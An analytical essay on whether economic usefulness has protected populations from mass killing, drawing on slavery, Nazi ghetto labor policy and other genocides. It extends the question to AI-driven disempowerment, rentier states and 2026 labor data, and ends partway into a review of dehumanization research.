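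Other conditions changed along with the demand for labor when the Americans took over. By 1852 the newcomers greatly outnumbered the Indians, who had few firearms and lived in many separate groups. Massacres often followed when starving people stole a few cattle. The Americans also wanted Indian labor. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* notes that Madley treats enslavement and forced labor as a form of assault in its own right, in which kidnappers murdered parents and sold their children into indenture. Some of these children survived because they could be sold, but many parents were killed so that their children could be taken.

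### Slavery and the cost of replacement

Owners who killed an enslaved person lost valuable property. This gave them a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, but they could do so for generations without granting enslaved people any rights. Economic usefulness therefore protects against killing much better than it protects against disempowerment.

How well economic usefulness protected enslaved people's lives depended partly on the cost of replacing them. An owner could need labor in general and still place very little value on any particular laborer's life. Slave ships brought about 390,000 Africans to what became the United States, where nearly four million enslaved people lived by 1860. Jamaica received about a million, some of whom traders shipped on to other colonies, but had only about 310,000 enslaved people at emancipation in 1834. While the trade lasted, Jamaican planters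 could work people to death and buy replacements. Many took more interest in births and infant survival once abolition threatened their supply, though the enslaved population kept shrinking after Britain banned the trade in 1807. Replacement cost explains only part of the difference between Jamaica and the United States. Growing sugar was also deadlier than most American plantation work, and tropical disease killed many people in Jamaica.

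### Was the Holocaust an economic plan?

In 1991 the German historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim published *Vordenker der Vernichtung*, later translated as *Architects of Annihilation*. Noakes, who reviewed the translation, summarized them as arguing that there was a rational purpose behind the Holocaust. *Population, Economics and Genocide*, a review article by the historian Martyn Housden (1995), sets out their argument and the replies to it. According to Housden, Aly and Heim began with academics who had thought since before 1933 that eastern Europe had too many people to industrialize. Under the Nazis, such experts staffed the planning offices of leading officials. Aly and Heim believed that these planners influenced policy, and that the planners saw the murder of the Jews as one part of a larger scheme to reduce the population of the east. The two historians even raised the possibility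 that food shortages in 1941, rather than racial hatred, had prompted the decision to kill.

The historian Dan Diner objected that Aly and Heim had taken the planners' documents at face value. Officials who already wanted to be rid of the Jews would naturally write memoranda about overpopulation and efficiency, so the documents show how they justified the policy, but not necessarily why they chose it. He also argued that the Nazis had redefined economic value, judging productivity by race rather than output, so that a Jew could be "superfluous" however much he produced.

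Aly replied that from 1938 the planners had treated the "Jewish question" and the wider population question together. He cited an October 1939 memorandum that combined the removal of Jews from what was left of Poland with more intensive farming. In his view, there were to be two genocides, first of the Jews and then of much of the Slavic population.

Housden tested these positions against the 38-volume official diary of Hans Frank, who ruled the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany had not annexed. The diary gives Aly and Heim some support, since it shows a long-term plan to clear the territory of both Poles and Jews. In March 1941 Frank announced that four to five million Germans would replace the territory's 12 million Poles over 15 to 20 years.

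But the Germans treated the two groups differently once they needed labor. In December 1942 Frank's government faced a food shortage that could have left two million Poles without official rations. Officials discussed letting the unproductive ones starve. Instead, Frank held back 200,000 tonnes of grain that Berlin expected, and in 1943 he decided to raise Polish workers' rations to 80% of the normal German level. He said he needed a quiet workforce. Over the same months the SS was murdering most of the Jews still alive in his territory. Housden concludes that the worsening war "meant life for Poles" and death for Jews, and that population economics was marginal to the Holocaust.

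This comparison is the best available test of usefulness alone, because the same rulers needed both groups' labor in the same war. The Poles' safety was conditional, however. Frank said in August 1943 that the land would one day be German and that the time to remove the Poles would come after victory. Housden adds that Frank had always allowed the Poles some minimal moral standing, so usefulness may not fully explain their safety.

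### Production against starvation in the ghettos

German officials who ran the ghettos argued openly about whether to feed people in exchange for work. Browning uses "productionists" for those who favored it and "attritionists" for those who were content to let the inhabitants die.

The authorities in Lodz sealed the ghetto on April 30, 1940, expecting to deport everyone in it within months. Until then, they supplied food only in exchange for money and valuables. The deportation fell through, the money ran out, and food deliveries stopped for some days in September, but no hidden wealth appeared. Hans Biebow, a coffee importer from Bremen who managed the ghetto, concluded that the inhabitants would have to earn their food. Chaim Rumkowski, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had proposed the same thing in April. Biebow's deputy, Alexander Palfinger, was indifferent to the inhabitants'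 rapid death or even considered it desirable. In October, the city's officials sided with Biebow.

The ghetto then became a large factory. It employed 5,000 textile workers in October 1940, 40,000 people in all by the summer of 1941, and 80,000 in the spring of 1943, almost the whole population. The share was that high partly because the Germans had killed people who did not work. In September 1942 they deported more than 15,000 children, old people and invalids to the Chelmno death camp.

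Productive workers still starved. In early 1941 an auditor calculated that the authorities were spending 23 pfennigs a day on food for each person, at most half of what they spent on a prisoner. Biebow lengthened the working week from 54 hours to 72, and complained in March 1942 that people were collapsing at work. The regional governor, Arthur Greiser, repeatedly refused better rations on principle because food for Germans was already hard to supply, so even a manager who wanted his workers alive could not get them food at the expense of people the regime ranked above them.

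Palfinger meanwhile moved to Warsaw, where in November 1940 the Germans sealed a ghetto that eventually held 445,000 people. He and his superior let the inhabitants starve for half a year. Early in 1941 the economist Rudolf Gater calculated that the ghetto consumed more than it produced. He gave the authorities four choices: pay a subsidy, accept the consequences of too little food, put the inhabitants to work, or reopen trade with the rest of the city. He estimated that feeding everyone at a minimal level without a subsidy would require 60,000 people to make goods for sale outside the ghetto.

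Walter Emmerich, Frank's head of economics, used the memorandum to argue that policy must start from keeping the Jews able to live. Emmerich was also one of the planners in Aly and Heim's account, so an economic outlook did not lead every official to favor murder. But it did make the inhabitants' lives depend on their economic value. Emmerich justified feeding people by the value of what they produced, so he would have had little argument for feeding those who could not produce enough.

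In April 1941 Frank sided with the productionists, and within weeks Palfinger and his superior had lost control of the ghetto. The change came too late for many people, and monthly deaths rose from just over 1,000 in February to more than 5,500 in July and August. Starving people slipped out to find food and carried typhus with them, and German officials responded by imposing the death penalty for leaving. In October Frank's chief of public health told a meeting of about a hundred doctors that they could let the Jews starve or shoot them, and the doctors applauded.

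The Warsaw ghetto's economy finally grew in 1942. Its recorded exports rose from 3.7 million zloty in January to 14.5 million in June, and in May deaths fell below 4,000 for the first time in a year. On July 22 the SS began deporting the inhabitants to Treblinka. Browning stresses that the decision to deport them came from Berlin and destroyed an economic experiment that had started to work. The ghetto's German managers did not resist it, because they had always regarded the ghetto as temporary.

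Historians have disagreed about what the managers wanted. Isaiah Trunk thought they had been assigned from the beginning to reduce the number of Jews, and that corruption or traces of humanity sometimes interfered. Browning replies that men carrying out a secret plan of attrition would not have petitioned for more rations or boasted to their superiors about falling death rates. His evidence is persuasive for Biebow and Emmerich, but much less so for Palfinger, who openly welcomed the deaths.

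Work was one of the few strategies available to the Jewish councils. *The Development of Holocaust Research*, a survey of the field, concludes that bribery and labor both ultimately failed. But work did delay the destruction of the Lodz ghetto, which the Germans kept running until August 1944, two years after they began emptying the Warsaw ghetto.

### Killing workers in the middle of a war

In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German governor of the Baltic states and Belarus, asked Berlin whether he was to kill all the Jews in his territory. Berlin replied in mid-December that officials were to disregard economic considerations as a matter of principle, according to a chapter by the historian Jürgen Matthäus in Browning's book.

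In November 1943 the SS killed Jewish forced laborers in the Lublin district even though Germany was retreating in the east and short of workers of every kind. Most of the Jews still alive in the district were forced laborers, and Himmler ordered their deaths after revolts in the Warsaw and Bialystok ghettos and at the Treblinka and Sobibor camps. At a meeting on October 19, Housden reports, a senior SS officer had asked for lists showing how many Jews in the camps were really working for Germany, with the rest to be "deported". But on November 3 and 4 SS men and police killed the workers too. They shot about 42,000 people, 18,000 of them at the Majdanek camp, beside ditches that prisoners had dug in advance. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Harvest Festival* calls it the largest German massacre of the Holocaust.

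The Jewish Foundation for the Righteous, an American charity that supports rescuers of Jews, describes a conflict between Himmler's policy of murder and the needs of Albert Speer, who directed arms production. Speer's needs made a difference in the Radom and Krakow districts, where Jewish workers in arms factories remained alive into 1944. In Lublin, Himmler had the workers killed despite the value of their labor because he feared another revolt. Forced workers who have tools and know a camp from the inside are useful, but they can also be dangerous. Similarly, the risk of revolt in the formal model gave rulers a reason to kill productive people.

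The Ottoman Empire also killed workers during a war. From 1915 its government deported and massacred the Armenian population, killing between 600,000 and 1.5 million people. The army had disarmed its Armenian soldiers and put them into labor battalions that built roads and carried supplies, and over the following months guards and irregular fighters killed most of those men. The historian Hilmar Kaiser has studied the Baghdad Railway, where thousands of Armenians dug tunnels that the army needed for its supplies. The railway company's German engineers protected them for a time, but in the summer of 1916 the government deported most of the Armenian workers, and prisoners of war took over some of the work.

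In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge killed many of the people a modern economy needs most. After emptying the cities in 1975, the regime singled out teachers, engineers, officials and doctors, often because of their links to the old government. Survivors remember cadres telling the evacuated townspeople that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. The country had several hundred doctors before 1975 and about fifty in 1979, although some of the rest had fled abroad.

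Those cadres judged usefulness by their own standard. They wanted a country of rice farmers and thought revolutionary zeal could replace training. They sometimes spared people whose skills they thought they needed. The historian David Chandler has described how the staff at S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh from which the regime sent more than 12,000 people to their deaths, kept alive a few inmates who could paint portraits of the leader or repair machines.

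Cambodia therefore shows a weakness in the original claim. If "useless" means "considered useless by the killers", every victim fits the description and no case could count against the claim. Testing it requires a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on the killing, such as a labor shortage or an army's orders for equipment. By that standard, the murdered workers of Lublin and the Baghdad Railway are clear counterexamples.

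### How much protection usefulness gave

All of these cases involve mass death, so they probably understate how well economic usefulness protects people. Where rulers left a despised group alone because they needed its work, there was no massacre for historians to study. Nobody has counted how often this happened, so the record cannot show how often usefulness prevented killing altogether.

In the cases that ended in mass death, economic usefulness mostly affected who died first and when. In Lodz, children, old people and invalids died before the factory workers. A delay can matter a great deal if the regime is running out of time, as Germany was by 1944, but it matters less under a regime that expects to last. Usefulness also helped only if the people who benefited from the work had a say in the decision. Biebow, the railway's engineers and the managers of Speer's factories all had reasons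 to keep their workers, but Himmler and the Ottoman government could overrule them. When a regime's leaders were committed to destroying a group, economic arguments rarely stopped them.

A lack of economic usefulness explains even less by itself. Every society contains large numbers of people who do not work, and hardly any have killed them for it. Nazi Germany paid pensions to millions of retired people while it was gassing hospital patients, although a pensioner cost more than 55 pfennigs a day. Both groups produced little or nothing, but the pensioners had paid into the system, had families throughout German society and belonged to no category the regime despised. Economic redundancy became deadly where rulers had already excluded people from the community they felt bound to support, or wanted something those people had, such as land or food.

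## How AI could make populations economically unnecessary to rulers

In all of these cases the rulers still needed somebody's work. Germany could shoot its Jewish laborers in 1943 because other people went on running its farms, railways and army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that needs hardly anyone's work would slowly stop serving its population, even if nobody in government wished people harm.

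### Two kinds of influence

People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or decide what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because these institutions cannot run without them. A government that depends on income tax needs people to earn well, and one that recruits its soldiers from ordinary families cannot treat those families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

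Citizens pay the state's taxes and serve as its soldiers, police, officials and judges. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government could tax the systems' owners and would gain less from educating everyone else. If machines did much of the work of soldiers and police, fewer people could refuse an order, and the authorities could predict and suppress protests more easily. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI system to understand their rights. The state could still choose to look after people, but it would lose less by neglecting them.

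Markets would change in a similar way. In the United States, payments for labor make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Firms build houses and grow wheat because workers have wages to spend on them. If the wages stopped and nothing replaced them, firms would instead make whatever the owners of AI systems wanted.

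The argument also covers culture. Ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out or lose to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep such an ideology going with few human followers, which could let it do far more harm.

They also expect these losses to reinforce one another. If voters respond to falling wages by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. AI companies can spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax, and governments hesitate to slow automation while rival states press ahead with it.

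Slavery showed that being needed does not by itself give people influence. People have gained influence mainly when they could withhold what was needed from them, by striking, evading taxes or refusing to fight. This suggests that AI could weaken workers well before it replaced most of them. If an employer or a government could get through a long strike by using machines, people might keep their jobs and still lose much of their bargaining power.

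Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and that people organize, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance mostly to explain why it might fail. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but with less effect, because a government that can do without its citizens' cooperation risks less by ignoring them.

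Jedlička's objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power quietly. He expects AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. If people fight back against disempowerment, they may keep their influence, but the struggle could lead to the kind of war or revolution in which most genocides have happened.

People can hand some tasks to machines without losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger in people permanently losing any realistic means to change such arrangements. A country that let AI systems run its tax office would keep its power if it could still dismiss them and hire people again.

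### What elites would have to gain

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related idea the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists see in oil states. In their account, governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten whoever is in charge. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason. A state funded by taxes on a few AI companies would earn no return on schools, just as a ruler funded by oil earns little from educating people who will never work on the wells.

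Moving from today's tax systems to that point could be difficult for governments. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that workers pay income and payroll taxes, while AI systems are not taxable persons. When a firm replaces staff with software, the state may lose revenue just as more people need its help. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to respond by making a deal with AI companies, which would pay more tax and gain a say in how the money is spent.

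Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He argues that European elites extended the vote in the 19th and 20th centuries largely because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories, and that governments built welfare states for a similar reason. Even a feudal lord, who specialized in violence, needed peasants to grow his food, but an owner of advanced robots would need no one. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and build its houses. Since the family no longer buys or sells anything, the state has no transactions to tax. He writes that under these conditions elites might leave the rest of the population "for dead, or worse".

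His argument supports the first half of that phrase much better than the second. A family with no use for its neighbors has no reason to feed them, but, as in the formal model of mass killing, that does not give it a reason to kill them. Carvalho's closest precedent is colonizers' destruction of indigenous societies, but many of those colonizers wanted the land. For the comparison to hold, the owners of AI would have to want something that everyone else still had.

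### Would competing states starve their own people?

*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a post on an internet forum, argues that rulers might gain power by killing their own people. The argument does not require superintelligent AI, AI that disobeys its makers, or hatred of the victims. States compete for power, which comes from military strength and trade. Both have always needed labor, so a government that killed its own people made itself weaker. Once AI does the work, a state could use the farms, power stations and factories that keep people alive to produce weapons and exports instead. A state that did this would become many times stronger than its rivals. They would have to copy it or be overrun, and most of humanity would die.

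One person who replied thought inertia alone made it unlikely that states would actively kill their populations, but agreed that spending on human welfare would come to compete with spending on autonomous weapons and supercomputers. They also noted that a country with fewer drones could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The author answered that the first countries to reach this stage would all have nuclear weapons already. But this supports the objection, because the original argument relies on nuclear weapons to explain why nobody would dare to stop the first state that turned on its people. The same weapons would protect a nuclear state that refused to follow its example. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be more exposed.

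The argument also depends on how much a state would gain by no longer supporting its people. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, so a government that took all of it would have a little over three times as much for everything else. But it could get most of that gain by impoverishing people. Keeping every American at the official poverty line, about $8,000 a year for each member of a family of four, would cost roughly 9% of GDP, so killing them would free only that additional 9%. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the share would fall below 1%, and supporting people would hardly weaken the state. These rough estimates assume that food and housing prices stay the same. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, keeping people alive would cost more.

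Competition between states therefore gives rulers a much stronger reason to impoverish people than to kill them. The danger would be greatest in a desperate war, when even a few percent of output might matter. In the Second World War, Germany cut the rations of hospital patients and Soviet prisoners while trying to keep its own workers and soldiers fed. If AI states behaved the same way, hunger would probably begin with prisoners, foreigners and others the government already considered outsiders.

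### How well the oil comparison holds up

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can fund themselves without much work from their people. Political scientists call them rentier states. According to the theory Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out in 1987, a ruler who does not tax people has less need to listen to them, and can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Researchers disagree about whether such rulers will pacify the rest of the population with generous welfare or keep the money and leave the public poor.

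Rulers with large resource incomes have sometimes provided for their populations and sometimes neglected them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in severe poverty while the president's circle controlled the money. Writers on AI sometimes mention only cases like Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, wrongly includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

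Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt will help people under advanced AI. A ruler who spends out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. If they are right, Oman's welfare spending shows what people can obtain without being economically necessary, but only as long as they can still threaten revolt.

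Researchers also disagree about how much damage oil does to politics. Ross's (2013) review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and is associated with the start of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil's political effects may exist only in some places or in some periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, argues that studies of the Middle East overstate oil's role, since governments there also collect rents from foreign aid, remittances and their own manipulation of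 the economy.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had a stable democracy, competent officials and an active press before it found oil, and its state investment fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per inhabitant. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive large oil rents. It is weaker evidence about what happens when rulers no longer need their population economically, because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and oil has supplied only about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

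The Gulf monarchies are harder for the theory to explain, because if rulers simply looked after the people whose labor they needed, migrants there would be better off than citizens. Citizens often receive secure government jobs, free health care and subsidized energy, although most private business could run without their labor. Migrants do most of the private-sector work, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they make up nearly nine tenths of the population. Yet they have far fewer rights, and their permission to stay usually depends on an employer. Benefits go to people whom the state regards as its own and who could threaten the ruling family from inside the country, while migrants are easy to replace and can be sent home.

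This pattern is partly reassuring for an AI transition, because it shows that a state can treat people well for decades without needing most of their work. But most Gulf citizens have little influence over their governments, so they are already in something like the comfortable version of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The protection also extends only to citizens, and the state decides who is one. Kuwait has refused nationality to the Bidoon, tens of thousands of long-settled residents, and since 2024 it has revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of other people.

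In some other countries, oil wealth coincided with mass violence. Sudanese government forces and allied militias drove people from the land around southern oil fields in the late 1990s and early 2000s, killing many of them. Oil also helped pay for the Iraqi army that killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988. The Sudanese government wanted the land its victims lived on, and the Iraqi campaign targeted areas that supported a rebellion, so neither government attacked people merely because it had no use for their labor. Oil gave these governments money for weapons and something to fight over, which fits the formal model's finding that peace fails when rents grow too large.

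AI differs from oil in ways that could make its effects worse. An oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and its wells eventually run dry. It also sells to foreign economies that depend on human work, whereas AI could replace people in every country at once. Other differences could make AI's effects milder. AI developers compete, and if good systems become cheap to run, as Carvalho thinks possible, there may be no very large rents to collect. Many oil states were also poor autocracies when the oil money arrived. Rich democracies would enter an AI transition with schools, courts and pensions that voters already expect to keep, and taking these away is usually harder than never providing them.

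### People who already produce little

The best reason to doubt the whole argument is that rich countries already spend heavily on people who don't have jobs. Only about half of all Americans have one. The rest are mostly children, students, retired people, parents at home and people who are ill or disabled. Public pensions alone cost the average rich country about 8% of GDP, and governments would have stopped paying most pensioners long ago if they served only the people who were useful to them.

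Someone who accepts the argument can reply that these people are not really outside the economy. Children will work later, and pensioners worked earlier and paid for the promise of support. Nearly all of them have relatives who work and vote, and most of the adults vote too. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger the workers it still depends on. In Germany in 1941, too, relatives, parishes and a bishop gave the regime a reason to limit the killing of patients. On this view, full automation would be different because there would be no workers left to speak for everyone else.

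The reply explains much of the support, but not all of it. Rich countries also care for people who have been severely disabled from birth and have no living family, although nobody would strike on their behalf. Law, habit and decency must account for some of this. The reply also treats work and votes as a single source of influence, but pensioners do not win elections by threatening to stop working. If ordinary people's work were no longer needed, they would still have a majority of the votes. Their influence would then depend on whether the people in control of the machines and weapons still obeyed election results.

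Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much people give out of decency when the recipients are neither voters nor family. For decades rich governments have given around a third of one percent of national income to people in poorer countries, and several, including the United States, cut their aid sharply in 2025. Keeping every American at the poverty line would take about 9% of today's GDP, so giving a third of one percent would leave most people destitute. In an economy thirty times larger, the same share would be enough. Whether goodwill alone could keep people alive therefore depends partly on how much richer AI makes the owners, and on whether land, food and energy stay affordable.

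The objection refutes the simple claim that states stop supporting people as soon as those people stop producing. It does not show that support would continue if no voter had any economic or military leverage, because no country has been in that position. The Gulf states come closest economically, but even there, military officers and government officials come from citizens' families.

### Where labor stands in late 2026

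The United States is a long way from that position. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. This counts against one economist's claim that firms were running out of people to hire, because a shortage of workers should push up pay.

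The US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that firms never made, so it barely shows in layoff counts.

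AI may explain only part of this gap. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), an earlier summary from the Burning Glass Institute, dates the start of the decline in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, and lists the correction of excessive pandemic hiring as another cause. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be about 1% of all US jobs. Spending on AI also creates some jobs. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November.

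AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable loss of jobs. The effect was largest for the lowest earners, while top earners showed no significant effect. This evidence is early because the data end before the latest AI systems, and both authors work for an investment firm. But it is consistent with the idea that workers can lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs.

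Workers still have most of their leverage. The economy cannot run without them, individual income and payroll taxes bring in about four fifths of US federal revenue, and the armed forces depend on more than a million people. Politicians and companies still behave as if mass unemployment would endanger them. For example, RAISE US, a nonprofit whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, has more than $500 million for retraining and job programs (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). Its chief executive, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, warns of unemployment that could "destabilize our country and our democracy". Carvalho says the welfare state came from this kind of fear.

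A loss of leverage should show up first as a fall in labor's share of national income. In the United States, that share has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a fall of ten points within a few years would be a clear break. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a rise toward the share that Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil would mean that the state needed its workers less. Strikes that no longer disrupted production and armies that needed far fewer recruits would be further signs. Rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

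## Dehumanization and its disputed role in mass violence

If people lost their economic leverage, they would depend more on the conscience of those in power. The usual explanation for why conscience fails is dehumanization, which means seeing or describing people as less than fully human, for example as animals, disease or objects without feelings. According to the standard theory, most people are reluctant to hurt others, and dehumanization removes that reluctance. Recent research supports the theory better for some kinds of violence than for others.

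### The standard theory and its measures

The psychologist Herbert Kelman developed the theory in the 1970s to explain massacres that governments order or permit. As Haslam (2006) explains in *Dehumanization*, Kelman thought that hostility leads to violence indirectly, by making perpetrators stop seeing their victims as individuals who make their own choices and as part of a community whose members care for one another. The victims then no longer arouse compassion.

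The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can escape this self-condemnation by thinking of the victim as a creature without hopes or feelings. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, participants acting as teachers chose stronger electric shocks for groups of students whom the experimenter had described in dehumanizing terms. Bandura considered dehumanization only one of several ways to avoid self-condemnation, along with using euphemisms and denying responsibility.

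Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization. The first denies people the traits that separate humans from animals, such as refinement and moral sense, and makes them seem like animals. The second denies them traits typical of human nature, such as warmth and individuality, and makes them seem like machines or objects. Racist propaganda mostly uses the animal form. The machine form can occur without hatred or conflict, and Haslam notes that writers on medicine, schools and computers have complained about it.

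Most measures of dehumanization are indirect and rely on questions about which traits or emotions a group has. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) instead asked participants openly to place various groups on the well-known drawing in which an ape-like ancestor gradually becomes an upright modern human, using a slider from 0 to 100. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* reports average scores of 91.5 for Americans, 83.7 for Mexican immigrants and 77.6 for Muslims. People who give a group a low score probably mean it is inferior or backward, without believing it belongs to another species.

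Across seven studies in three countries, these dehumanization scores predicted hostile attitudes better than prejudice alone did. They strongly predicted support for torture and violent retaliation after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the murder of a British soldier in Woolwich the same year. But the scores also jumped immediately after such attacks, so violence can cause dehumanization as well as result from it.

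### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, distinguished two motives for hurting people. Some perpetrators have no particular wish to hurt the victim but accept the harm as a means to something else. Others want the victim to suffer because they think he deserves it. The researchers expected dehumanization to make only the first kind of violence easier, since punishment makes sense only if the victim can intend wrong, feel pain and understand why he is suffering. They therefore measured dehumanization narrowly, by asking how far the victim could plan, feel pain, love and hate.

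They ran five experiments with Americans recruited online. In the table, r is a correlation, and a negative value means that people approved of harm more when they saw less humanity in the victims.

| Experiment | Participants | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of existing practices | 187 | Sweatshops and animal experiments: r = −0.39 | Executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers: r = −0.01 |
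| 2. Approval of drone strikes | 101 | Strikes that also kill Iraqi civilians: r = −0.34 | Strikes that kill ISIS terrorists: r = 0.11 (not significant) |
| 3. Willingness to break a man's thumb (1 to 7) | 363 | For $2 million: 4.64 without personal details, 3.90 with them | Because he recruits poor women into prostitution: 4.04 without details, 4.13 with them |
| 4. Humanity of a stranger (1 to 5) after imagining pricking the stranger's finger | 352 | For $10: 3.91, against 4.46 with no imagined harm | For being cruel: 3.98, against 3.78 |
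| 5. The same, with the stranger asleep | 362 | 2.99, against 2.85 | 3.60, against 2.98 |

A correlation of −0.39 is moderate, meaning that differences in perceived humanity would account for about 15% of the variation in approval. It also combines two very different cases, because half of the "victims" were laboratory animals.

The causal claim depends mainly on the third experiment, the only one in which the researchers varied the description of the victim and then measured willingness to harm him. Leaving out the personal details raised willingness to harm him for money by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect, but made no difference to willingness to harm him as punishment. However, the direct test of whether the effect differed between the two motives was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). The experiment is therefore fair evidence that dehumanization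 makes people more willing to harm for gain, and weaker evidence that it has no effect on their willingness to harm as punishment.

In the fourth experiment, imagining violence changed how people saw the victim, rather than the reverse. People who imagined hurting a stranger for $10 then rated the stranger as less human, perhaps to feel more comfortable with the idea. In the fifth, people who imagined punishing a cruel stranger in his sleep rated him as more human.

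In the third experiment, the researchers "dehumanized" a man by leaving out his name, looks and personality and calling him only "a man". This is closer to how people appear in a database than to propaganda that calls them rats or cockroaches. Fincher and other critics objected that such a narrow definition ignores kinds of dehumanization that might contribute to moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) called the narrowness a strength because it lets researchers distinguish failing to see someone's mind from merely disliking them.

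### Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for evidence from an actual genocide by studying Nazi propaganda. They took the passages about Jews from 140 speeches, pamphlets and other texts in an online archive of English translations. These passages came to about 57,000 words and dated from November 1927 to April 1945. Software counted words for two mental capacities, experience (such as "hurt" or "enjoy") and agency (such as "plan" or "think"). The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941.

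Before that date, words for experience gradually became rarer in passages about Jews, falling by an estimated six or seven words in every thousand over nearly 14 years. These words became more common in other passages from the same texts, so a general change in style does not explain the fall. Growing hostility does not explain it either, because words for negative emotions showed no trend. Once the mass murder had begun, words for agency jumped by almost five in every thousand. Propagandists wrote more about Jewish "plans" and used words such as "evil" and "infernal" more often. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists were now portraying Jews as demons, highly intelligent but morally subhuman.

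The fall in experience words is the more convincing of the two results. Agency words rose sharply by almost the same amount in passages that had nothing to do with Jews, which suggests that the war changed the propaganda as a whole. The data behind both results are limited. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, most of the missing months were before July 1941, and a single person selected the passages. The study also lacks a similar count for a minority that a regime vilified for years but did not massacre, so it cannot show whether a fall in experience words is a warning sign of killing or a normal feature of any long hate campaign.

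Rai and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the earlier period. They suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims, since committed Nazi officials already hated Jews.

### Over's challenges and the replies

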